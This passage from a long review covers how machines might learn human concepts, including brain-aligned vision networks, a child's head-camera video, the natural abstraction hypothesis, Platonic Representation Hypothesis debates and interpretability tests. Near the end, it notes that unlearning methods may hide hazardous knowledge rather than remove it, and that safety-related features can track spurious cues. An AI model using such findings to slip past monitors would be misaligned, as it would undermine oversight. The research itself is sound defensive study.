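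For a small vision transformer, the average match with eight sets of recordings rose from 0.529 to 0.535, where 1 means predicting everything in the recordings except noise. This closed a little over 1 percent of the remaining gap to 1, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.3 to 76.9 percent. The largest network tested improved slightly more, from 0.539 to 0.547.

The change is small but real. Training on shuffled pairs of pictures and recordings lowered the match instead of raising it. Training on one set of recordings usually improved the match with others, even from a different species or type of scanner. The gains grew with the amount of brain data and showed no sign of levelling off. But the score depends at least as much on how one measures it. Gokce and colleagues raised the average on six of the sets from 0.516 to 0.527 without changing the vision network, by using a more flexible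 method to predict the recordings from its vectors.

These results don't show whether the network's concepts came to agree more with people's similarity judgments. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) suggests that a model can get much better at matching those judgments while getting slightly worse at predicting brain activity. It starts with models that predict a person's brain activity from a picture, and tunes them so that pictures people judge to be similar produce similar predictions. When the models were tuned on the person's own judgments, agreement with those judgments rose by 190 percent on average, while the accuracy of the predicted activity fell by 9 percent. With judgments pooled from many people, the figures were 119 and 7 percent. These are relative changes, and a large increase is easier from a low starting value.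 The two measures also differed in Mehta and Bonner's results, where eight-class networks matched brain activity about as well as 1,000-class networks, or somewhat better, but matched people's judgments much better.

Human similarity judgments can help programs interpret brain recordings, depending on the judgments. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes programs that use scalp electrodes to identify the picture a person is looking at, by matching the electrical signal to the picture's vector. The programs did better with vectors from DreamSim, a method that tunes image networks on human similarity judgments, than with the original vectors. Two other methods of making networks more human-like, gLocal and Harmonization, brought no such improvement. The first, an earlier technique from Muttenthaler's team, uses the THINGS choices. The study attributes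 the difference in results to the human data behind each method.

### What one child sees and hears

Unlike the networks described so far, the one in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) learned from one person's everyday experience. A head-mounted camera recorded what a child saw and heard for short periods between the ages of 6 and 25 months. From 61 hours of this video, the researchers took about 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly by the child's parents. They trained the network to match each utterance with the frames from the same moment, much as CLIP matches captions with images.

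They then gave the network a word such as "ball" and four frames from the child's own videos, one of which showed the right object. It chose correctly 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When they shuffled the utterances among the frames before training, the network did little better than guessing. CLIP, which had learned from far more images, scored only about 5 percentage points higher on the same test.

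This is also language supervision, but the signal is weaker than captions because a parent may say "do you want the ball?" before the ball is in view or after the child has turned away. The network still learned some words solely from the sights that tended to accompany them. But its concepts were narrow. When tested on pictures the child had never seen, each showing a single object against a white background, it was right about 35 percent of the time. It also received the speech as written words, so it didn't have to find the words in a stream of sound as a child does.

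Some of what the network learned did not come from the words. In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) found units in the same network that responded to kinds of objects whose names were not in its vocabulary. Someone could attach names to these units afterwards.

The child's movements shaped the video, since the child turned towards things, picked them up and brought them close to the camera. But the network only watched, so it could not feel weight or texture, or pick something up to see what was underneath. Text models lack this kind of experience most, as Qihui Xu and colleagues found when they compared ratings of touch and movement, and a head-mounted camera supplies almost none of it.

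Being able to act is not enough either if the learner doesn't know what to look for. Lampinen and colleagues let agents experiment on objects, but only the agents that had learned to produce explanations benefited from doing so. The experiments took place in a very simple simulated room, though, so the result is only weak evidence about a robot with a sense of touch.

### Teaching by moving the robot's arm

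People teach one another many skills by showing instead of telling, and a demonstration can convey a concept that the teacher would struggle to define. Suppose a robot carries cups of coffee, and its owner wants it to keep them away from laptops. Robots that learn from people usually describe a path $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as its length and its height above the table, and give each feature a weight $\theta$ for how costly it is. They then assume that people choose paths with probability

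$$P(\xi) \propto e^{-\theta \cdot \phi(\xi)},$$

so that the cheaper a path is, the more likely a person is to demonstrate it. If the owner pushes the arm onto a different path, $\xi'$, the robot can treat the push as a correction and update the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\big(\phi(\xi') - \phi(\xi)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Features that increased because of the push become less costly, and features that decreased become more costly.

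This works only if the list contains the feature that the person has in mind. Suppose the robot's path was 1.0 metres long, and the owner pushed the arm around the laptop, which made the path 1.2 metres long at the same height. If the list contains only length and height, the paths differ only by the extra 0.2 metres. The robot therefore lowers its penalty for length, and next time it may take a detour where there is no laptop. This is another shortcut, but it arises because the robot has no feature for laptops, whereas the snow detector relied on the snow behind the wolves even though the right feature was available.

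Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, let the person add the missing feature. When none of the known features can explain a correction, the robot asks for a new kind of input. The person moves the arm from a position where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to one where it is absent. A small neural network then learns a score $\phi_{\text{new}}$ that falls along the way, from pairs of positions in which the earlier one, $s$, should score higher than the later one, $s'$:

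$$P(s \text{ above } s') = \frac{e^{\phi_{\text{new}}(s)}}{e^{\phi_{\text{new}}(s)} + e^{\phi_{\text{new}}(s')}}.$$

A single movement through ten positions gives 45 pairs of positions, so a few movements can provide a lot of training data. The robot then adds the learned feature to its list and uses the correction to learn how much that feature matters.

The movement conveys more than the word "laptop" would, because it also shows the robot how close is too close, a distance the owner may never have put into a number. But it is ambiguous in the way that Quine's pointing is. An arm moving away from a laptop at the table's edge also moves away from the edge and towards whatever is on the other side. The person has to vary the starting points and directions to separate these possibilities, just as a teacher of "dax" needs a blue triangle. A few words would often do this faster. Andi Peng and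 colleagues used words this way when they had a language model pick the relevant features before the demonstrations began.

Odd-one-out choices can also help robots learn people's preferences. In *SIRL* (2023), Bobu, Liu and colleagues showed people three robot motions at a time, asked which two were the most similar, and trained a representation of motions on the answers. The robot could then learn a person's preferences from fewer examples, because its representation already reflected the differences that people notice. The similarity judgments directly affected what the robot did next, which is what agreement in use requires, whereas AligNet's tests involve only similarity and classification.

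### The signals side by side

Each signal fills some of the gaps in language but not others. The costs in the table are for a person or team starting from what is publicly available.

| Signal | What it constrains | What it costs | Agreement it improves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, descriptions and explanations | Which features and kinds of thing have names, and which of them matter | Little, where people have already written the text | On cases, and on similarity between kinds | It omits what people don't mention, and a name alone doesn't rule out the background |
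| Similarity judgments | How near things are to one another | Millions of choices, plus a strong network to extend them to new pictures | On similarity, most of all between broad categories | They name nothing, and the answers change with the question |
| A few broad classes | Which large groups belong together | A trained network to draw the boundaries, or a few yes-or-no decisions per category | On similarity between broad categories | They give no reason to order things within a group |
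| Brain recordings | Which stimuli produce similar brain activity | Hours in a scanner for each person | With brain activity; a gain in agreement with people's judgments is unproven | The signal is noisy, and in vision the gains are tiny and accuracy drops slightly |
| A child's video and the speech around it | Which sights go with which words in one child's life | Months of recording and transcription | On cases, in familiar surroundings | The concepts carry over poorly to new pictures, and video lacks touch and action |
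| Demonstrations and corrections | Which features of a situation matter for a task | A person's time for each new feature | In use, within that task | The robot may lack the right feature, or another one may explain the same movement |

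## Would machines arrive at human categories without being taught them?

All of these signals come from people, and most are expensive. Machines would need much less teaching if the structure of the world led any capable learner to the categories people already use. A machine might form the concept "tree" simply because the concept is useful for prediction, and people would then only have to find it inside the machine and name it.

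### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, which introduces his research project on it, splits it into three claims:

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains the information that is relevant far away from it.
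2. Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.
3. Human compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.

As an example of the first claim, someone predicting when a sled will reach the bottom of a hill needs to know its position and speed, but can ignore the motion of nearly all its molecules.

The first claim could be true without the second, if several summaries worked equally well and different learners settled on different ones. The second could also be true without the third. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and that a superintelligent machine might likewise have natural concepts that people still lack. Evidence that neural networks resemble one another therefore supports convergence, but it supports human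 compatibility only if the networks also resemble people.

### When one learner's concept must be present in another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a limited form of convergence. They consider two learners, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and make the same predictions about them. Each learner explains the connection between the two with a hidden variable, or latent. Alice's latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

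- Mediation: once we know $\Lambda$, neither observation tells us anything more about the other, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- Redundancy: $X_1$ alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$, and so is $X_2$.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions. Two well-separated portions of the gas have the same temperature, so we can find it by examining either one. Once we know it, we learn nothing more about the molecules in one portion by examining those in the other.

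If Alice's latent $\Lambda$ is natural, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out the value of hers. $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine $\Lambda$, so they share that information. They are independent given Bob's latent, so it must account for everything they share, including $\Lambda$.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that no other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent, since once he knows $X_1$ he can learn nothing more from it about $X_2$. Alice's latent then follows from Bob's only if $X_1$ alone determines it. Bob could also use $X_2$, so each variable alone must determine Alice's latent, as the redundancy condition requires.

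The theorem guarantees that Alice's concept can be recovered from Bob's latent, but not that Bob uses that concept in his reasoning. If Bob tracks the speed of every molecule in a gas, the temperature can be calculated from his latent, but he may never treat two equally hot gases alike. Some pairs of observations also have no natural latent, and the proof doesn't show that "chair" or "promise" is one.

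### Checking the conditions on a coin

Suppose a coin with an unknown bias lands heads 700 times in 1,000 flips. The bias meets the mediation condition exactly, because once we know how often the coin lands heads in the long run, earlier flips don't help us predict later ones.

Redundancy is harder to satisfy. If each flip counts as a separate observation, the bias fails this condition, because a single head is compatible with almost any bias. A weaker version requires only that we can recover the latent after dropping any one observation, and the bias approximately meets it. Our estimate is 70 percent with all the flips, 69.97 percent without one of the heads, and 70.07 percent without one of the tails.

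Wentworth and Lorell instead consider two batches of 1,000 flips and treat each batch as one observation. With only two observations, the two versions of the condition are the same, since dropping one observation leaves only the other. Either batch is enough to estimate the bias to within about three percentage points, because two standard errors are $2\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 1000} \approx 0.029$. Other candidates for the latent do well on one condition but fail the other.

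| Candidate latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Exact | Approximate |
| The side that came up more often | Fails | Nearly exact |
| The full sequence of the first batch | Exact | Fails |

If all biases are equally likely beforehand, two batches have the same majority about 98 percent of the time. But even when we know that the majority is heads, the batches are still correlated, since 900 heads in the first batch makes 900 in the second far more likely than 550. The full sequence of the first batch has the opposite problem, because nobody could reconstruct it from the second.

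If the theorem's conditions nearly hold, Bob's latent nearly determines Alice's. Everyday categories may meet those conditions less closely than the coin does. A zoologist could identify a wolf from either its skull or its howl, which is a kind of redundancy. But two wolves from the same pack have more in common than their species, so they are not independent even given that both are wolves.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

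*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained for different purposes on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the objects outside. In this analogy, the shadows are the data the networks are trained on, such as photographs and sentences.

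They give three reasons to expect convergence. When a network has to do more tasks, fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions.

They also prove convergence in an idealised world where each event produces exactly one image and exactly one description. A network that learns which observations tend to occur close together in time ends up with vectors for which

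$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}.$$

The fraction is how much more often $a$ and $b$ occur together than they would by chance. If wolves and snow occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, the fraction is 8 and adds $\log 8 \approx 2.1$ to their similarity. This holds for both images and descriptions, so a vision network and a language model arrive at the same table of similarities.

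That table might still differ from a human one. It places wolves close to snow, whereas people who sort things by kind would place them close to dogs. Huh and colleagues offer it as only one candidate for what networks converge on. For colours, though, they found that co-occurrences in small photographs and in text both give roughly the arrangement that people perceive.

To test real networks, they used images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten nearest images according to a vision network and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, and counted how many of the pairs were the same. With $n$ image–caption pairs and $k = 10$ neighbours, the score is

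$$s = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| N_{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_{\text{text}}(i) \right|,$$

where $N_{\text{image}}(i)$ and $N_{\text{text}}(i)$ are the two sets of neighbours. Language models that predicted text better had higher scores, as the hypothesis suggests. But the scores reached only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Two unrelated networks would share about 0.1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment.

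### How much of the convergence survives

Larger networks can appear more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two such reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. When vectors have many dimensions relative to the number of items, even random vectors produce similar tables of similarities. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match well by luck.

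Their correction is to shuffle the pairing of images and captions many times and find a threshold $\tau$ that the shuffled scores rarely exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52. Both have a calibrated score of 0.17, so the apparent improvement disappears.

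Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One of their measures was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole tables of similarities, as representational similarity analysis does. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation between ability and the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

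Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even this agreement is local. In the original set of 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours are about 1 percent of the collection, and some have little in common with the image because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, a vision network might find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they searched 15 million images, the overlap between the vision network DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision networks, or two language models, still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. The overlap between vision and language held steady only when the number of neighbours was kept at 1 percent of the collection.

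Koepke and colleagues infer that images and text share broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't seem to fully explain the difference. Their comparison on ImageNet photographs fits this account less well. The account would lead us to expect vision and language models to agree clearly more on the arrangement of whole classes than on the images within a class. Agreement on whole classes was about 84 percent of the agreement between vision models, hardly higher than the 77 to 85 percent within single classes.

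Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that both corrections may go too far. They show that the global trend can disappear because of how Gröger and colleagues calibrate the best match over all layers. For one family of language models, this calibration turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its original direction, so they consider global convergence an open question. They also argue that the collapse in large collections is at least partly due to scale, since the ten nearest of 15 million images are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024. This explanation is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' main point, because networks of the same kind did far better on the same fine-grained test.

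*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses a third measure, which tests for global agreement by comparing minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the links shared by vision and language models join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local one.

The only agreement between machine and human categories that all these studies support is therefore on broad groups. Language models also learned these groups most easily from text, and vision networks could learn them from as few as eight classes.

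### Word meanings in networks trained on images

An image network trained without captions can learn something about what words mean. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) tested DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*. They wrote each of 1,481 words and names across each of 96 photographs and recorded the network's vector for each picture. They then subtracted the vector for the same photograph with a scrambled patch in place of the word, and averaged the differences over all the photographs to get one vector per word.

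For each country, they checked whether its capital was among the ten items nearest to it, out of the 1,560 other items in the vocabulary, which included 80 invented words. They did the same for words and their synonyms. Guessing would succeed 0.6 percent of the time.

| Network | Trained on | Finds the capital | Finds the synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-H | Images | 60% | 6% |
| DINOv3-7B | Images | 60% | 10% |
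| DINOv2-G | Images | 0% | 1% |
| CLIP-B | Images and captions | 55% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B (reads the words as text) | Text | 97% | 74% |

The two largest DINOv3 networks did about as well as CLIP on capitals, since a five-point difference is within the margin of error for only 60 countries. In DINOv3-H, the written words also matched the things they name. For more than half of 200 class names, the vector for the written word was closer to photographs of the right class than to photographs of any of the other 999 classes. The match was almost as strong when the researchers used only photographs without visible text.

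DINOv3 was trained on images alone, but some of those images contained words. Most came from public Instagram posts, which include signs, labels and text that people have added. Gjølbye and colleagues suggest that the network could have picked up associations from words that appear together or from the scenes around them. This might explain the difference between the two tests, since a holiday picture may well contain both "Berlin" and "Germany", but people seldom write two synonyms on one sign. The researchers have not established where this structure comes from. Model size alone isn't enough to produce it, since DINOv2-G has over a billion parameters and shows none of it.

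### One rotation between models

If two networks have the same table of similarities, their vectors can differ only in rotation, reflection and the position of the origin. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) looked for such a rotation between the directions that make different models produce particular words. Their comparison comes closer to testing agreement in use because it concerns how an internal state affects the output.

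For each word $t$, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word:

$$v_t = J^{\top} u_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the word's output vector, and $J$ is a matrix describing how a small change at that layer affects the final layer, averaged over many texts. A rotation from one language model's word vectors to another's was fitted on 6,000 words and tested on 300 others.

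Each test pushed the second model along the rotated vector and measured how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. A push towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". The test then compared these changes with those produced by the second model's own vector for the word. In the middle layers, the correlation was 0.78 for the rotation and 0.85 for the best linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space. The rotation's correlation was therefore 92 percent of the best linear map's.

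Rotated vectors also worked between language and vision. Researchers gave Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, a picture with a dog in each half. When they added a rotated "elephant minus dog" vector to the left half, the model reported an elephant there and still reported a dog on the right. In tests with 24 pairs of objects, it named the new object in the altered half 92 percent of the time. But Qwen3-VL was trained on images paired with text, so it had already learned to connect the two.

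Nineteen image classifiers that had never received text provide a cleaner test. A rotated word vector from a language model multiplied the odds of the matching class about twentyfold. On a logarithmic scale, this was only 23 percent of the effect of the classifier's own vector. The figure for transfer from classifier to language model was 20 percent. About two thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes, so much of what transferred was the broad category.

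The result was weakest for networks trained without labels. When Murphy and Brostow attached simple classifiers to DINOv2 and DINOv3, the overlap with language models in this kind of comparison was 0.140, lower than the 0.174 for networks with random layers. The label-free networks may still have the concepts, because their ordinary activations did align with those of language models. The method measures how internal directions affect a named output, and these networks had no such output until the researchers added one. V-JEPA 2, a label-free video encoder, did agree with other video models, but that comparison used a larger classifier that V-JEPA 2's developers had trained on 174 labelled actions.

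Fitting the rotation between language models and image classifiers also required people to supply nearly 600 class names whose meaning in both was already known. The rotation then worked for classes outside that list, so if two systems arrange their concepts similarly, people may need to match only some of the names by hand.

### Were any of these systems untaught?

Language models learn from text, which divides the world into human categories. Image classifiers learn to sort images into classes that people chose. Even unlabelled photographs reflect what people thought worth photographing, and the subject is usually near the middle and in focus. A camera left running in a forest would avoid some of these choices, but engineers designed its sensor to record colours roughly as human eyes see them.

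Researchers' choices may also make networks more alike. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often try to build systems that reason and perform like people, and that methods succeed partly because they suit available computer chips. Networks could therefore converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

The networks in these studies that come closest to being untaught are those trained on images without captions or labels, and the evidence on them is mixed. Takahashi and colleagues could match almost none of the objects in such networks to their human counterparts without using the objects' names. But DINOv2 agreed well with people on broad categories after researchers added only a matrix fitted to human choices, so it must have learned many of those distinctions from photographs alone.

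Two networks can also match because both learned the wrong feature. If every wolf in a set of photographs stands in snow, two networks trained on those photographs could both learn to detect snow and match each other perfectly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, arguing that some of the reported alignment may be spurious and that the hypothesis needs a stronger criterion for what a representation is about. To find out what a representation is about, researchers would have to study what it does when the system performs a task.

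### Concepts that depend on purposes

An untaught learner might form different categories from ours because it has different goals. In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader argues that people in the same environment develop different concepts depending on their tasks and tools. Traditional Polynesian navigators keep track of a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it might not exist. The navigators also had great difficulty with maps drawn from above.

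The same reader gives an example from law. American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes were invented, this would have let owners forbid flights, so the law changed. The concept of land ownership had served certain purposes, and people redefined it when it got in the way of another.

Wentworth replies that purposes affect which natural concepts a mind uses, but not what those concepts are. People on an equatorial island may never need the concept "snow", but if they do acquire it, it will be the same concept everyone else has, because natural concepts are approximately discrete, with gaps between them. He argues that this is why people can learn what a word means from a few examples. If there were endless slightly different concepts of snow, a listener could not tell from a few examples which one a speaker meant.

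This argument is more convincing for "snow" and "tree" than for "blue", because shades of colour have no gaps between them, and Russian and English divide them differently. Learning from a few examples is also weaker evidence about machines than about people, who have similar brains and often similar upbringings. The theorem on natural latents assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into observations, but a navigator and a mapmaker may divide it differently.

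Another commenter doubts that all human concepts are natural in this sense. "Tree" depends mostly on trees, but "justice" probably also depends on human social instincts, which came from a long and partly accidental evolutionary history. A machine could hardly derive those instincts from physics. But the commenter adds that a concept can become natural because influential agents use it, and Wentworth agrees. Ideas of justice and ownership affect where people build fences, whom they punish and which routes aircraft take, so learning them would help any machine predict human behaviour. The machine would then be learning them from people, and it could use them to predict a judge's decisions without applying them to its own, let alone having justice as a goal.

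## How can one check what a named concept means to the model?

A machine that predicts judges' decisions probably has some internal pattern that tracks what judges consider just. If a researcher finds the pattern and calls it "justice", that name is little evidence of what the pattern means to the machine. The pattern might be active in the wrong cases, have no effect on what the machine does, or track something that merely tends to accompany justice, such as formal legal language. Researchers test for each problem separately, and a concept can pass one test but fail a stricter one.

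### Reading a concept with a probe

The weakest test uses a probe, or small classifier. Researchers take the representations $x$ of labelled photographs, some of wolves and some of other animals, and fit a list of weights $w$ and a number $b$ so that

$$p(\text{wolf}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for the wolves and close to 0 for the rest. If the probe also works on new photographs, the layer contains enough information to recognise wolves.

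A probe may combine information that the network itself never combines. Suppose a "canine" unit has the value 1 for dogs and wolves and 0 for cats, while a "pet" unit has the value 1 for dogs and cats and 0 for wolves. Subtracting the pet unit from the canine unit gives 1 for a wolf, 0 for a dog and −1 for a cat, so a probe can identify the wolves perfectly. But neither unit represents wolves, and the later layers might never do the subtraction. The probe does it because the researcher supplied the labels. Similarly, probes can read from CLIP's vectors which attributes belong to which objects, but the similarities CLIP computes between images and captions hardly reflect this.

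Conversely, a network's behaviour can suggest that it lacks information it still has. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

### Does the name predict when a unit is active?

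Researchers can also start from the network's units and look for names that fit them. They collect the texts or pictures that activate a unit most strongly and have a language model write a label. To test the label, they give it to a judge, usually another language model, which predicts whether the unit will be active on new inputs. This is a stricter test than a probe because the unit existed before anyone looked for the concept.

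The obvious units to label are single neurons, but for years they seemed unsuitable. Anthropic (2023) described many of them as "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in the image network Inception responded to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which split each vector into a few directions:

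$$x = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \varepsilon.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. Researchers then label the features instead of the neurons. A plausible label does not prove that the network learned the concept, because sparse autoencoders can find features with plausible labels even in networks with random weights.

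In 2026 several groups returned to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argued that most neurons in modern language models are understandable. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the open language model Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90 percent of these positive and negative sides had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

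Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as ordinary generalisation, since each step is a reasonable extension of the one before. But no person would put those three things in one category, so what a neuron detects may not match a human concept even when the way it developed is understandable.

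In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others tested written labels more directly. They had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe them. A judge given a description could tell passages where the neuron was active from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This comparison is easy, because passages about Colorado and passages about ski resorts both differ clearly from random text. A judge might still confuse the passages that activate a Colorado neuron with those that activate a ski resort neuron.

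Their simulation test is harder. They switched off a neuron, which worsened the model's predictions, and then replaced its activity with values that a judge had predicted token by token from the neuron's description. The predicted values undid 73 percent of the damage that replacing the activity could undo. They restricted the test to strong activations, which affect the model most. Some neurons remained polysemantic, including one that mostly concerned Colorado but had a rare second role involving tornadoes.

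Even if every neuron had a good label, people might have too many labels to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their prediction error within 2.9 percent of normal. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the largest model has many more neurons.

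A label that predicts when a neuron is active may also miss what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. The neuron makes "John" more likely, which connects the two, since the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is the Gospel of John. The neuron's automatic label, written from the texts that activate it, does not mention John. When Shone and Dunlap looked at effects in this way, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

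### Changing the concept

To find out what a concept does, researchers change it and observe the output, either by steering or by ablation, which removes a direction instead of adding one. Suppose the later layers compute a score $v \cdot x$, and we add $\alpha$ times a probe's direction $w$ to the representation. The score becomes

$$v \cdot (x + \alpha w) = v \cdot x + \alpha\,(v \cdot w).$$

If $v \cdot w$ is zero, the change has no effect however large $\alpha$ is. A probe can therefore be perfectly accurate along a direction that the rest of the network does not use.

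Stevens and colleagues use sparse autoencoders for such experiments on image networks. They change one feature's activity from $f_i$ to $f_i'$, rebuild the vector and add back the autoencoder's original error. The result is $x + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$, so only the chosen feature changes. Editing a feature for a bird's markings changed the predicted species. In a network that labels the parts of a scene, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" and leave the other labels in place.

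A label can predict a feature's activity very well even if the feature has little effect. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, handles people's names. The prompts were sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Using a sparse autoencoder, Munigety found features that were strongly active when a particular name was the right answer and much less active when the same name was the wrong one.

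These features are excellent by the standard of the labelling test, but removing one lowered the right name's log-odds lead over the wrong name by only about 0.7, from an average of 3.73. The odds in favour of the right name therefore fell from about 42 to 1 to about 21 to 1. Even with fifteen such features removed at once, the model chose correctly on 98 percent of prompts.

The fifteen features accounted for only 31 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 99.7 percent for the full autoencoder, so the model could have encoded the answer in many other places. Features that distinguished more sharply between right and wrong names tended to have weaker effects (r = −0.56). This is one task in one small model, but it is a reason not to choose features by how closely their activity matches a name.

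The right test depends on how the concept will be used. A feature that has no effect on the model's behaviour can be adequate for monitoring, which only requires detection, but not for changing that behaviour. In Shone and Dunlap's safety tests, single neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered models about as well as trained methods.

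### Separating a concept from its usual companions

A unit can pass all of these tests and still have the wrong name. Suppose an image network has two units. Unit A is 1 when the picture shows a wolf, and unit B is 1 when it shows snow. The last layer does not use A. It computes the score $4B - 2$, which the usual formula converts into a probability.

| Photograph | Unit A | Unit B | Probability of "wolf" |
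|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | 1 | 1 | 88% |
| Husky on grass | 0 | 0 | 12% |
| Wolf on grass | 1 | 0 | 12% |
| Husky in snow | 0 | 1 | 88% |

If the researcher has only photographs like those in the top two rows, a probe will find wolves easily, and both units will get the label "wolf". Changing A does nothing, so steering correctly shows that the network doesn't use it. Changing B from 0 to 1 changes the network's answer from "husky" to "wolf", as the label predicts. B therefore passes the probe, the labelling test and the steering test. Only the bottom two rows show that B means snow and that A is the unit that means wolf.

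To build the bottom two rows, someone has to think of snow as something that often appears with wolves. That is easy, but it is harder to list what usually appears with "honest" or "harmless" behaviour. It might be a polite tone, the absence of tools, or the name Claude, all of which have accompanied good behaviour in training.

Munigety ran a version of this test on GPT-2 by changing the other words in the prompts, using new names and rephrasing the sentence. The features often remained active in the right cases but lost much of their effect on the answer. The model still solved the task in the same way, since copying the output of one important component from one prompt into another transferred the answer almost completely before the rephrasing (1.02, where 1 is complete) and after it (0.96). So even if someone has confirmed a feature's effect on one kind of text, the feature can activate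 in the right cases on another kind without having the same effect.

### Asking the model what a new word means

In all these tests, a person or another model first proposes a name. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) instead taught a language model a new word from examples, then asked the model to define it.

They used Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. To teach a word $c$, they added "Give me a $c$ answer" to ordinary questions and paired each question with a response that had the intended quality, such as being one sentence long. They then adjusted only the new word's vector $e_c$, to make those responses more likely:

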